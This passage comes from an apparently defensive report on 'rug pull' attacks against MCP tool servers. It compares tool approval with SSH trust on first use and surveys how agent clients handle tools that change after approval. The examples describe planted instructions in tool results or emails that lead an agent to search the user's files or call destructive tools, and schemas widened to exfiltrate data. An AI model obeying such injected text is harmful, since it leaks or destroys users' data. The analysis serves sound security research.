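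A client that keeps both the hash and the key detects the rewritten definition and the new party, but not changed code. Ameur and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, in which a server changed its behavior but kept the same input schema. The attack succeeded under every rule they compared for deciding when to ask the user again, from accepting every change to asking about any change.

The damage that changed code can do depends on where it runs. The wallpaper program can search the Documents folder directly only if it runs on the user's machine. A remote version could misuse only what the agent sends it, but it could also influence what the agent sends. The client adds each tool's results to the model's context, so the server could return a picture with instructions for the agent to read the folder, and the tool's definition would still match its hash.

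The key row of the table is the record SSH uses, and it catches only an outsider replacing the server. SSH's designers chose a record suited to that threat. Using the same record for tool approval would give the same protection, which is useful when domains expire, but it would miss the two events people usually mean by a rug pull.

### The five assumptions applied to tool servers

SSH's security depends mostly on the assumption that first contact is honest. A tool server can be honest at first contact and still seriously harm the user a month later. If the first description is harmful, a client that pins it will accept it from then on without warning, yet will raise an alarm if the operator removes the harmful part.

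A client that stores only a tool's name cannot check at later contacts whether the tool's definition has changed. A client that stores a hash can detect changes only in the fields the hash covers. Microsoft's fingerprint covers the description and schema, but a definition can also include a display title and annotations. A client that skips confirmation for tools marked read-only needs a hash that covers that marking. The client also has to decide when to compare. SSH compares keys whenever it connects, but MCP no longer has sessions, and a client may reuse a stored tool list for as long as the server's time limit allows.

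SSH host keys rarely change for legitimate reasons, partly because a host key is separate from the work the server does. An administrator can replace nearly every program on a machine and keep the key. A tool's definition is part of the product, so it tends to change whenever the product does. Ameur and colleagues give the example of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a user who had restricted commands with one interpreter in mind no longer knew what the agent could run.

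That example has no real parallel in SSH. A changed host key belongs either to the right server or to someone else, and someone usually knows which. A warning about the `shell` argument would be neither a false alarm nor the detection of an attack, because the argument was an ordinary feature from the usual developers but gave the agent more power than the user had approved.

A changed tool definition is harder to verify than a changed SSH key. An SSH user who sees a changed key can call the administrator, who is on the user's side and can give a definite answer. A tool user would naturally ask the operator, but in a rug pull the operator is the suspect. Tool users do have one advantage, because they can read the definition. They can see that a wallpaper tool now mentions financial documents, while reading a new key reveals nothing. Reading the definition helps only if the harmful part is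 in the text.

Rug pulls break the assumption that a server whose identity has not changed will still behave acceptably. Metere describes a server that passes an identity check and later gives a read-only tool the power to modify data. The identity check is still correct because it is the same server. Metere's design therefore verifies the server's identity and uses a separate monitoring layer to check that what it offers has not changed.

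That monitoring layer records each tool when it first sees the tool after the server is admitted, so it too relies on trust on first use. The identity now comes from a signature by a party the client already trusts, but the user still accepts the first version of each tool without an outside standard to compare it with.

### Other ways to describe the problem

Rashidi describes the change after approval as a gap between "time of check" and "time of use". The term comes from ordinary programming errors, such as when a program checks that a file is safe to open, an attacker swaps the file, and the program opens the substitute. The description fits tool approval well in one respect, because it assumes that the attacker can alter the checked object and will choose when to do so. It covers all three events in the wallpaper example, since in each the agent uses something other than what the user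 checked.

The comparison with time-of-check to time-of-use bugs is less helpful for choosing a fix. A programmer usually closes the gap by checking and using the same copy of the object, or by making the two steps inseparable. A client can use the same copy of a tool definition by keeping the approved text and giving the model only that, but it can't do this for code on someone else's computer, because it never has a copy. Making the two steps inseparable would mean asking the user before every call, the interruption people save an approval to avoid. The gap in a program also lasts a fraction of a second, while a tool approval may stand for months, during which the operator has honest reasons to change the tool.

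The decision the user faces is closer to approving an app update that adds permissions. Ameur and colleagues point out that when an update adds a permission to a browser extension, the browser disables the extension until the user agrees. The same rule for tools would let a spelling correction through silently but ask again about the new `shell` argument. It treats approval as consent to a certain amount of power, which is probably closer to what people mean than consent to an exact text.

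The comparison assumes that something outside the extension enforces the permissions. A browser can stop an extension from reading a page it has no permission to read. An MCP definition has no binding list of permissions, and its input schema describes what the agent may send without limiting what the server does with it. If the user's client or operating system had enforced the two permissions in the wallpaper example, the search of the Documents folder would have failed. Even with enforcement, an extension that already has permission to read every page can start copying those pages to its owner without asking for a new permission.

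A tool server is like an unpinned dependency, meaning outside code that a project uses without fixing its version. Microsoft's specification classifies rug pulls as supply-chain attacks, which reach users through software they obtain from someone else. DataStax's *MCP trust* documentation describes the usual remedy, a lockfile that lists every tool, prompt and resource a server offers, with a hash of each definition. If a definition changes, developers see the difference and review it as they would a new version of a library.

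This description has advantages over the SSH one. It treats change as normal and has developers review it, since they are better placed to judge it than a user who wants to finish a task. For a local server, it can also cover changed code. A client that pins the exact package version and checks its hash will run the same program every time, so the new wallpaper code would not start without a new decision. This doesn't cover anything the program downloads while it runs.

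A remote tool server has no package to pin, and it can change between two calls or behave differently for two customers. In the example from *Why MCP security is different*, the operator serves a different description without updating a package. A lockfile like DataStax's would catch that change, but not a change in the code behind the definition. A downloaded library, by contrast, stays the same until the developer replaces it, and everyone who downloads a given version should get the same files.

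These descriptions are compatible. Trust on first use best explains why users feel safe after the first approval and what an operator's key would add. It gives little help in judging a change made by the party that holds the key, which is the main problem in a rug pull. The best test for such a change seems to be the one from the permission comparison, whether the change gives the tool more power, and dependency management has the best-developed routine for applying it. The account of checking and use explains why none of these works fully on remote code.

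### The defense that approval means trust in an operator

A defender of current practice could argue that nothing goes wrong at approval, because a user who adds a tool server decides to trust whoever runs it and never approves a particular definition. Nobody expects an SSH client to ask its users again when an administrator installs new software on the server. People who use email in a browser accept new code from the provider all the time, and very few would want a prompt for each change. Metere criticizes the result but says that the missing trust checks "are not bugs in MCP" and lie outside the scope its designers chose.

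The defense is strongest for well-known operators. A company that connects its agent to Google's email server has a contract, and Google has a reputation to lose. If Google carried out a rug pull, the company could complain or sue, as it could over any other breach of trust by a known party. Asking employees to approve every revised description would probably add little protection.

If the defense is right, though, clients should record something that identifies the operator, such as a key, and check it at every contact. A saved tool name doesn't identify the operator, and the server's address is only a rough substitute, as the expired domain in the wallpaper example shows. Clients would also need to tell users who the operator is, in a form they can check, before asking them to trust it. On this view, hashes of definitions matter less and a change by the real operator needs no new approval,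 but the client still has to be able to tell whether the operator is the same.

It would also place more weight on the user's initial reasons for trusting an operator. When the operator is an unknown developer in a public list, the user's main evidence is often that the tool looks harmless and works, and a patient attacker can build a tool that does both. Users would need evidence that is hard for an attacker to produce, or a limit on what the server can reach if their trust is misplaced.

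The protocol's wording fits the defense poorly. One of the Model Context Protocol's key principles is that users must "explicitly consent to and understand" access to their data, but a user can't understand an operation that the operator hasn't yet invented. tianpan.co distinguishes the *grant* (what the user agreed to and learned about the tools when connecting the server) from the *inventory* (what the server offers now). On that account, a tool added later was never part of the grant, and an agent that calls it acts without authorization even if the operator is honest.

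Trusting an operator is also different from letting an agent use everything the operator offers. Metere trusted Google to run the email server the project would use, but worried that someone could plant instructions in an email or a web page and cause the agent to call a destructive tool, such as one that deletes every message. The project's client therefore allows only a fixed list of tools for reading and drafting mail, and refuses any other tool before contacting the server. If Google added a new tool, the agent could not use it until someone put it on the list.

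## How well people check a first contact and notice a change

Two of the five assumptions depend on what people do. When someone has to compare a fingerprint or read a tool's description before accepting it, the assumption that the first contact is honest depends on how well they check. A mismatch warning helps only if the person who sees it responds sensibly. Researchers have measured both behaviors with SSH keys, encrypted messaging apps and websites. These studies tested fingerprints and browser warnings, not AI agents, so their results apply to tool approval only by analogy.

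### Whether people check at all

The abstract of *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) is one word, "No." Gutmann had planned an experiment on look-alike keys, which an attacker makes by generating keys until one has a fingerprint close to the real one. A published tool automates the search. In Gutmann's example, the two fingerprints both begin with 86:9c:cc and end with d7, but most of the digits in between differ.

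To learn how often users checked fingerprints, Gutmann asked the support staff of two large organizations with several thousand computer-literate users. The staff could not recall or find a record of anyone, over several years, calling or emailing to verify a server's key after it had changed. Gutmann dropped the experiment with look-alike fingerprints because the number of known checks was already zero.

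This evidence is weak in some ways because it relies on the staff's memory and records. A user might have asked a colleague or found the fingerprint on a web page without the support desk knowing, and Gutmann doesn't report how many keys changed or how many users saw a warning. But the question was about changed keys, and OpenSSH's changed-key warning gives users more reason to ask than an ordinary first contact does. Gutmann came closer than the other researchers here to testing that warning, although nobody observed what users did when they saw it.

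An attacker can sometimes avoid the changed-key warning altogether. When SSH had two versions that used different keys, a tool called ssharpd intercepted the connection and reported a different version from the one in use. The client then had no stored key to compare, so it showed the milder prompt for a new server. A tool operator could try something similar against a client that compares definitions by name. If the operator replaces a tool called `search` with one called `search_files`, the client asks the user to approve a new tool instead of warning that a tool has changed.

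People who use encrypted messaging apps can also compare fingerprints to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. Few seem to do it. Livsey, Petrie and colleagues (2021), in *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints*, surveyed 62 people, most of them with university degrees. In the survey, 94% used a secure messaging app and 87% agreed that private conversations on such apps were important, but 82% had never compared a fingerprint. Livsey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which 21 of 28 computer science students tried and failed to verify the other person's key in the messaging app Signal.

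The share of attacks that users catch at first contact is roughly the share of users who check, multiplied by the share of checkers who notice a mismatch. If 5% check and 87% of those notice, users catch 4.4% of attacks. A fingerprint format that raised the share who notice to 97% would increase the total only to 4.9%. Persuading 20% of users to check the old format would increase it to 17.4%.

### How well people compare two codes

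For the largest of the comparison experiments, *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, 2016) recruited 1,047 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person saw a business card next to a phone, both showing a security code, and clicked to say whether the codes matched. Four of the 40 scored comparisons were attacks. The researchers assumed the attacker could match 80 of the code's 112 bits, including the beginning and end, where people tend to look.

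The study tested six ways of writing the code. Two of them used lists of unrelated words, one from the email-encryption program PGP and the other from the messaging app Peerio.

| Format | Part of an example code | Average time | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 18e2 55fd b51b | 11.2 seconds | 10.4% |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | ddrf l7nv dpea | 10.2 seconds | 8.5% |
| Numbers | 2016 507 6420 | 10.6 seconds | 6.3% |
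| PGP words | locale voyager waffle | 13.0 seconds | 8.8% |
| Peerio words | bates talking duke | 8.7 seconds | 5.7% |
| Sentences | That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer | 12.3 seconds | 3.0% |

Sentences did best, with a statistically significant advantage over every format except the Peerio words. The instructions told participants not to look for spelling changes, which may have helped the word-based formats a little. The six formats did not include OpenSSH's current one.

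Longer codes are harder to compare. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie, 2023), 162 people compared pairs of numbers shown side by side, in the style of the codes that WhatsApp and Signal use. In the attack pairs, one group of five digits differed, just after the midpoint. Participants accepted 13.2% of these pairs as matching when the numbers had 20 digits, 30.9% at 40 digits and 43.5% at 60 digits, the length the two apps use. At 60 digits, 31% of participants missed all four attacks. They rejected fewer than 3% of matching pairs at any length.

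These results come from people who were paying some attention, since the researchers excluded 22 others who failed a basic check, for example by accepting completely different numbers as a match. The participants seem to have stopped comparing as soon as they saw a difference. At 60 digits, they typically took 3.4 seconds to reject two unrelated numbers and 10.7 seconds to accept two identical ones.

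A shorter code would not necessarily be safer, because short codes are easier to forge. To match all but one group of digits, an attacker would need about 2²⁹ hash computations for a 20-digit code and 2⁹⁵ for a 60-digit code, including the repeated hashing that WhatsApp and Signal use to slow such searches. A computer can do the first with modest effort, but the second is almost certainly impractical. The 43.5% figure is therefore the share of near-matches that people would accept if an attacker could produce one, not the chance that a real attack on WhatsApp would succeed.

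Pictures are quicker to compare than text, but an attacker can search for two that people confuse. Azimpourkivi, Topkara and Carbunar (2020), in *Human Distinguishable Visual Key Fingerprints*, tested Vash, a program that turns a key into an image. They generated 10,000 Vash images and used a machine-learning model of human perception to pick out 150 look-alike pairs from about 50 million. Paid online workers judged 24 of the 150 pairs (16%) to be the same. The researchers then repeated the search with their own system, which they had trained to produce images that people can tell apart. The model found only one candidate pair, and the workers could tell the two images apart.

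The choice of format can make an even larger difference than it did in Dechand and colleagues' experiment. Tan and colleagues tested eight formats on 661 people in 2017. Simulated attacks succeeded 6% of the time with the best configuration and 72% with the worst, according to the abstract in the research library CPS-VO.

In all of these experiments, participants saw both codes at once. SSH users often can't do that, and neither can two people messaging from different places. *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (Shirvanian, Saxena and George, 2017) compared the two situations in a laboratory with 25 students. An examiner played the other person in the conversation, sitting either beside the participant or in another room.

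Participants accepted fewer than 3% of false codes when they sat beside the examiner. When the examiner was in another room, they accepted 13% of false images, 26% of false codes that the examiner read aloud over a call, and 40% of false numbers that arrived by text message. The phone showed one app at a time, so participants had to remember part of a number while they switched from the message to the app. If only one digit differed, they accepted the number 60% of the time. They accepted 7% of completely different numbers and rejected 23% of matching numbers.

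The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had 25 people and a few trials of each method. The difference between the remote and side-by-side settings was statistically significant, but the differences between the three remote methods were not. SSH users who follow the usual advice to confirm a fingerprint with the administrator by telephone are in something like the remote setting, since they have to match what they hear with what they see.

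Hearing a code is less of a problem if it is short and made of words. Livsey and colleagues asked 62 participants to compare five-word codes, 20 times by reading both and 20 times by listening to a recording of one. Each set included two attacks, and participants missed few in either set. Listening caused more false alarms, with the typical participant rejecting one of 17 matching codes when listening and none when reading.

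People would probably miss more attacks in ordinary use than in these experiments. Three of every five codes that Shirvanian and colleagues showed for each method were false, and Dechand and colleagues used attacks in one comparison out of ten, while a real user may go years without meeting one. In a pilot study, Dechand and colleagues found that participants who met attacks often were more alert and caught many more of them. Laboratory participants also had nothing else to do, whereas a real user is trying to send a message or log in. However, most attackers would not bother to produce a near-match, and a completely different code is much easier to notice.

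### What people do when a warning appears

A browser shows a warning when it can't verify a website's certificate. As with a changed SSH key, the cause may be innocent. But the browser can show this warning on a first visit and lets most users continue after a click or two, while OpenSSH by default refuses to connect if a key has changed.

In early experiments, most people ignored certificate warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews a 2006 study by Dhamija and colleagues in which 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a warning without reading it. Only one of the 22 could later say what the warning said.

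*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the design of a certificate warning affects how people respond to it. As Akhawe and Felt summarize the study, 100 people in a laboratory looked up information on websites, using one of three browsers, and met a certificate warning. On their own bank's website, 90% of participants clicked through the small dialog box in Firefox 2, and 90% clicked through the warning in Internet Explorer 7, which took one click. In Firefox 3, which had a new warning, 55% clicked through. On a university library's website, where less was at stake, the rates were 95%, 100% and 60%, in the same order. The same researchers had also surveyed 409 people online, and fewer than half expected to continue after such a warning.

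Laboratory studies probably exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on warnings, more than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

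Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by recording how people responded to about 25 million real warnings in May and June 2013. The data came from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage statistics. Firefox users clicked through 33% of certificate warnings and Chrome users 70%. In the ordinary versions of the two browsers, users clicked through between 7% and 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake websites that try to steal passwords).

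The two browsers' certificate warnings looked different, and Akhawe and Felt concluded that the user's experience of a warning can have a large effect. They could not attribute the whole gap of 37 percentage points to design, because Chrome did not let users bypass warnings on certain important websites, which removed some of the cases in which people would have been most careful. They estimated that this could explain up to 15 points. The number of clicks probably mattered little, since 84% of people who made the first two of Firefox's three clicks also made the third.

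Trust on first use is another cause of the difference between the browsers' acceptance rates. When a Firefox user accepted an unverifiable certificate, the browser stored it by default and did not warn again unless the certificate changed. Chrome warned the user on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one such website but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one acceptance in two warnings (50%) and Chrome nine in ten (90%), although the person behaved the same way in both. Akhawe and Felt also suspected that Chrome's repeated warnings tired people and made them pay less attention to each one, but did not measure this directly.

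Their results also bear on the assumption that legitimate changes are rare. People obeyed malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct, far more often than certificate warnings, many of which may have been false alarms. This is what one would expect if people learn from experience which warnings to believe, but the warnings also differed in wording and in the danger they described, which could also explain the gap.

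Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but 57% of those about an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the website worked before, whereas a website with an unknown issuer has always caused a warning. A changed SSH key or tool definition is more like an expired certificate, since something familiar has changed. If this explanation is right, people notice such changes to some extent, though they still clicked through more than half of the expired-certificate warnings.

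Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for those on Windows. Users of Chrome's daily test version clicked through 55% of malware warnings, compared with 23% for users of the ordinary version. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks, although in Chrome, Linux users clicked through fewer malware warnings than Windows users did. Many people who add tool servers to coding agents are developers, but their skill may not make them careful about approvals.

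Malkin and Egelman (2018) report in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* that better design has since raised the share of people who heed browser warnings, while earlier research suggests that many still don't understand what the warnings mean. Malkin and Egelman asked more than 6,000 users why they reacted as they did at the moment a real warning appeared.

### From comparing codes to judging tools

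None of these studies tested whether people notice a changed tool definition, but their results can still help with the parts of the task that tool approval shares.

A fingerprint comparison has a right answer, so researchers can calculate an error rate. Someone who reads a tool description has to predict how a model will respond to the text and what the operator's code will do with the results. Two careful people could disagree about the new `shell` argument in Desktop Commander without either making the kind of mistake that Turner and colleagues counted.

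People's error rates in comparing codes matter least when the client does the comparing, as with a stored hash, but the person still has to act on the result. In a study by Shirvanian and colleagues, an app compared two codes by scanning the other phone's screen, and one participant reported a match although the app had found a mismatch.

If the client shows only a tool's new definition when it asks for approval, the user has to compare it with their memory of the old one, perhaps from weeks earlier. This is probably harder than remembering part of a number while switching apps. A client can avoid the problem by showing both versions with the changes marked, so that the user only has to decide whether the changes are acceptable.

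Attacks are also easier with tools. Instead of searching for a look-alike fingerprint, a tool's operator can put a harmful sentence in the middle of a long description. Sentences did well in Dechand and colleagues' experiment, but that result is little reassurance for tools, because participants only had to notice that a word was different. A user can easily see a harmful instruction in a tool description and still take it for a reasonable part of how the tool works.

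Gutmann's finding probably carries over best, because its cause is not specific to keys. Checking a fingerprint means stopping work to ask someone else, and people who add a tool server are also in the middle of other work. But a tool description is readable and already on the screen, so more people may look at it than would check a fingerprint. How many would is still unknown and can't be determined from the SSH evidence.

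The browser studies are the best guide to re-approval prompts, which a client shows when an approved tool has changed. They suggest that the wording and layout of the prompt will matter, and that people will pay less attention if most prompts turn out to be harmless. People clicked through between 7% and 70% of warnings depending on the browser and the type of warning, and a re-approval prompt differs from all of them, so these rates can't predict how often people will approve a changed tool. The effect of re-approval prompts will also depend on how often legitimate tools change, since that determines how many prompts a user sees.

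To measure approval fatigue, researchers need the share of harmful requests that people approve, because the overall approval rate can be the same for careful and careless users. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A user who reads every request and rejects exactly those ten approves 99% of all requests. A user who rejects ten at random has the same approval rate, but on average approves 9.9 of the ten harmful requests. To measure the share of harmful requests approved, a researcher has to know which requests are harmful, usually by planting them. Akhawe and Felt faced the same difficulty with certificate warnings, because they could not tell which were false alarms.

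An experiment could test how well people notice harmful changes to tools they have already approved. Participants would use an agent for their own work over several weeks, with a client that asked for approval again whenever a tool's definition changed. Most changes would be ordinary updates and a few would be harmful, with safeguards to keep real data from leaving the machine. Researchers could count how many harmful changes people accepted and how many harmless ones they refused, and compare a prompt that gives only the tool's name with one that marks the changed words. The harmful changes would have to be rare. If one in ten were harmful, as in Dechand and colleagues' comparisons, participants would soon learn to expect them and would probably do better than people who had seen only harmless updates for months.

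## What agent clients check after approval and how often tools change

People can judge a changed tool only if their client notifies them of the change, and they are more likely to take notifications seriously if they are rare. In 2026, several research groups tested clients, read their source code and compared successive releases of tool servers. Their findings indicate how far current software meets these two conditions.

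### What clients do when an approved tool changes

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products on 30 September 2026. They ran four of them against a test server that changes its tool in the middle of a session. The tool, `read_file`, can at first read only files inside a sandbox. The server then removes that limit and adds a `webhookUrl` argument without changing the tool's name or description, and it notifies the client that the tool list has changed. After fetching the new list, the client calls the tool with a value that only the new definition allows. A client that checked its approvals against tool definitions would stop at this call and ask the user.

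Three of the products are software development kits (SDKs), libraries that developers use to build their own clients. Four are finished applications, and one, mcp-scan, is a security scanner.

| Product | Evidence | What happens when an approved tool's input schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Run, source read | Sends the wider call; the application learns of the new list only if its developer has written code for that |
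| MCP Python SDK | Run, source read | Same |
| Vercel AI SDK | Run, source read | Sends the wider call; an optional check reports that the tool has changed |
| VS Code (agent mode) | Source read | Keeps the approval, because it identifies the tool by its name |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the list; its permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Unknown |
| Cursor | Documentation | Unknown; its list of allowed tools goes by name |
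| mcp-scan | Run, source read | Gives no warning; it compares only a hash of the description |

None of the six products whose behavior the researchers could determine asks for approval again after a tool changes. Only two of them, VS Code and Claude Code, are agent programs that people use directly, and the only evidence for Claude Code is its documentation, which may not match what the program does. The others are SDKs and mcp-scan. An SDK has no user of its own to ask, though an application built on one could still check for changes, and mcp-scan checks servers without running an agent. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor doesn't mention such a check, but they could still have one.

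Up to version 0.4.5, the scanner mcp-scan stored a hash of each tool's description, so it could detect when a description changed. Its makers removed this feature in version 0.4.6.

MCP does not require clients to seek approval again, as Rashidi confirmed in a July 2026 test, so none of these clients breaks a rule by not asking.

ChatGPT, which was not in the survey, handles changes differently. It seems to work from a stored copy of a custom server's tool definitions until someone updates it. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes how a company's administrators refresh the tool list from the workspace settings. OpenAI's developer guide tells developers to select "Refresh" after changing a tool's name, description or schema, and to confirm that the new details appear. If ChatGPT does use a stored copy, a server's operator can't show the model new text without a person's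 help, so ChatGPT gives more protection than a client that automatically accepts every change. How much more depends on whether the administrator sees what has changed before accepting it. Developers who confirm the new details are only testing their own work. For published plugins, OpenAI says it reviews tool updates continuously.

ChatGPT also limits how long a saved approval lasts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, it asks by default before using any tool that the server hasn't marked read-only. A user can have it remember an approval, but only for the current conversation. An operator who makes a tool harmful can therefore exploit an old approval only until that conversation ends. The drawback, as with Chrome's single-session certificate exceptions, is that users see the same prompt repeatedly, with no indication of whether anything has changed.

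### Clients that never ask

The survey assumes that the user approved the tool, but many clients have no approval step unless someone turns it on. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source products that can use MCP servers, 25 applications and 16 SDKs. An AI coding agent traced what each product's source code does when the model makes an ordinary tool call under default settings. A second agent from a different vendor independently traced 20 of the products and reached the same result on all of them.

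Researchers found no approval step by default in 32 of the 41 agent clients they examined. These were all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose, Open WebUI and n8n. Seven other applications, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, prompt the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI uses the server's annotations to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a language model.

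Yao and colleagues also tested seven of the products with their own small server, which can delete notes. When asked to delete one note, opencode and four SDKs deleted it without showing an approval prompt. Crush and Codex CLI, run interactively, showed a dialog first, and cancelling it stopped the deletion.

These figures concern the prompt before a call. The user still had to add the server by entering a command or an address. In the 32 products, that may be the only decision the user makes, and they may make it without seeing any tool's description. SSH's `accept-new` setting also skips the question at first contact, but it stores the key and refuses a changed one afterwards. A client that never prompts gives the user no later chance to notice a changed tool.

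The two surveys give different impressions of VS Code, and both are right. A user who approves calls one at a time sees each call's arguments, so a new `webhookUrl` would at least appear on screen. A user who has saved an approval for `read_file` would not see it, because VS Code applies the approval to any later tool with the same identifier.

The share of clients without a prompt depends on which clients a study counts. Yao and colleagues chose well-known open-source projects and paired each one with every destructive tool in a sample from the official MCP registry. They counted a tool as destructive if it can delete data irreversibly, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without human approval under default settings. Adding seven closed-source applications, which they classified from documentation, lowered this to 47.5%. Another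 2026 study that they cite, by Majeed and colleagues, found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of MCP client applications on GitHub, close to the nine of 25 applications in Yao and colleagues' study that have any check at all. Actual use can differ from the default settings, because an organization can turn approval on and a user tired of prompts can turn it off.

A server can also ask for confirmation itself by sending a question for the client to show the user. An estimated 90% of destructive tools in the registry have no server-side confirmation. Yao and colleagues read the code of 168 tools that ask by default and found that 130 still run if the client cannot pass the question on. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS said they skip their own confirmation because clients already control destructive calls, but many clients evidently don't. Server-side confirmation would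 not protect against a rug pull anyway, because the operator who makes the tool harmful also controls the question.

If every client prompted for each tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would be interrupted more often. Among tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the client asks would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The calculation assumes honest servers because the study mainly concerns models that make mistakes or follow planted instructions.

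### How often tools change

Trust on first use works best when legitimate changes are rare. The evidence for tool servers is mixed, since most change little but a few change constantly.

The most direct evidence comes from releases that Ameur and colleagues collected. These cover the MCP project's official reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party servers on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. They sampled up to 20 stable releases of each package from January 2025 to September 2026, installed each one with the supporting software available on its publication date, and requested its tool list. They got responses from 604 of the 657 sampled releases, covering 39 packages. Comparing each release with the next one from the same package gave 565 pairs.

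Across the pairs of releases compared, existing tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times. In another 807 cases, only the tool's description or title changed. The newer releases also added 907 tools. The official servers supplied 337 of the pairs but only 87 of the schema changes.

Tool changes add up over longer periods. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions and compared each server's first tools with its latest ones. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%. If a user approved the first version of such a server and never checked again, more than half of the tools they approved would since have changed or disappeared.

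Two studies of the official MCP registry cover many more servers, but in less detail. The registry is a public list that gives each server's short description, the packages that contain its code and the addresses of its remote services. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 entries for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and the description changed in 3.3%. Three quarters of the entries that Bharti could follow for long enough never changed, and the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

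Because the same servers kept changing, an average can be very misleading. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed. If each change had fallen on a random server, 35.8% would have changed within 30 days, three times the share Bharti measured. One user may therefore see almost no changes, while another with three or four servers that change often sees them every week.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 4,547 of the 21,643 servers in the registry, or 21%, had changed their description, packages or remote addresses between published versions. This roughly agrees with Bharti's figure of a quarter, though the two studies covered different periods and counted different fields. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, the share was 51.1%, and 40.6% had made such changes while keeping every identifier the same.

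Neither study shows how often tool definitions change. Kraishan found no tool definitions in the registry's 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. The "description" in Bharti's study is a summary of the whole server, at most 100 characters long. A client cannot look up last month's definition of a tool in the registry, so it needs to have kept its own copy.

The registry records something close to the "new party" event in the wallpaper example. Kraishan counted 370 servers, 4.2% of those with several versions, that kept their name while moving their remote service to a different host. Most of these moves are surely ordinary changes of hosting company, as Kraishan says, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish them from a takeover. Recording the operator's key could help, since an honest operator can keep using the same key after moving to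 a new host, while someone who has only acquired the old address wouldn't have it.

Gutmann's inquiry among support staff didn't count how many SSH keys had changed, so this comparison uses an assumed rate. If administrators replaced every host key once a year, an SSH user would see at most two changes per server in 21 months. The third-party releases in Ameur and colleagues' set come from 13 packages. On average, each package changed the definition of an existing tool about 146 times over a period of up to 21 months, or at least seven times a month. Someone who installed every release, not just the sampled ones, might have seen more changes.

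### Four rules for asking again

The client's rule determines how many of these changes the user is asked to approve. Ameur and colleagues applied four rules to their 565 pairs of releases and counted how many approvals each would require for existing tools.

| Rule | Asks again when | Official servers | Third-party servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pin | Anything in the definition changes | 109 | 1,895 | 2,004 |
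| Schema pin | The input schema changes | 87 | 1,110 | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps | The agent's authority may have widened | 40 | 605 | 645 |
| Compatibility | A call that used to work might now fail | 24 | 593 | 617 |

Each rule would also trigger an approval prompt for each of the 907 added tools, since nobody has approved those yet. Including them, the full pin triggers 2,911 prompts and SchemaCaps triggers 1,552.

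The full pin is the simplest rule and the closest to what SSH does. Under it, users would get an average of about 3.5 approval questions per update, but hardly any server is close to that average. The rate is 8.3 for third-party servers and 0.3 for official ones, so a user of official servers could approve every change by hand and see a question about once every three updates.

The table counts each tool separately, but a client could ask about a whole release at once. One server for automating mobile phones added two file-path arguments to 37 of its tools. The table counts this as 37 approvals, though a user could reasonably make one decision about all of them. Grouping changes by release would limit the number of questions to at most 565 under any of the rules. But each question would be longer, and a harmful change to one tool could more easily go unnoticed among 36 harmless ones.

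The compatibility rule comes from ordinary software development, where a new version is acceptable if everything that used to work still works. It is the wrong test for security. A client using it would silently accept Desktop Commander's new `shell` argument, for example, because every old call still worked. Of the 580 schema changes that kept all old calls working, 412 let the agent send something it could not send before, and the client would not ask the user about any of them. It would ask when an update makes an optional argument required, which may break the user's work but gives the agent no new power.

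SchemaCaps compares what the agent may send before and after the change. For each argument *a*, it takes the set of values that the old definition allowed, *V*old(*a*), and the set that the new one allows, *V*new(*a*). The old approval carries over only if

*V*new(*a*) ⊆ *V*old(*a*) for every argument *a*,

meaning that every value the new definition accepts was already acceptable under the old one. Leaving an argument out counts as a value. Before the update, Desktop Commander's `execute_command` tool rejected anything except a command and a time limit, so the only permitted "value" of `shell` was its absence. The new definition permits absence or any text at all. The second set is larger than the first, so the client suspends the tool and asks. If an update instead cut the maximum time limit from an hour to a minute, the new set would lie inside the old one and the approval would stand,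 although some old calls would now fail.

The client also asks for approval again when the server's identity changes, the server withdraws a read-only marking, a declared default changes, or an object that used to reject unknown fields begins to accept them. It does the same when the rule gives no clear answer, for example because one argument's permitted values depend on another's.

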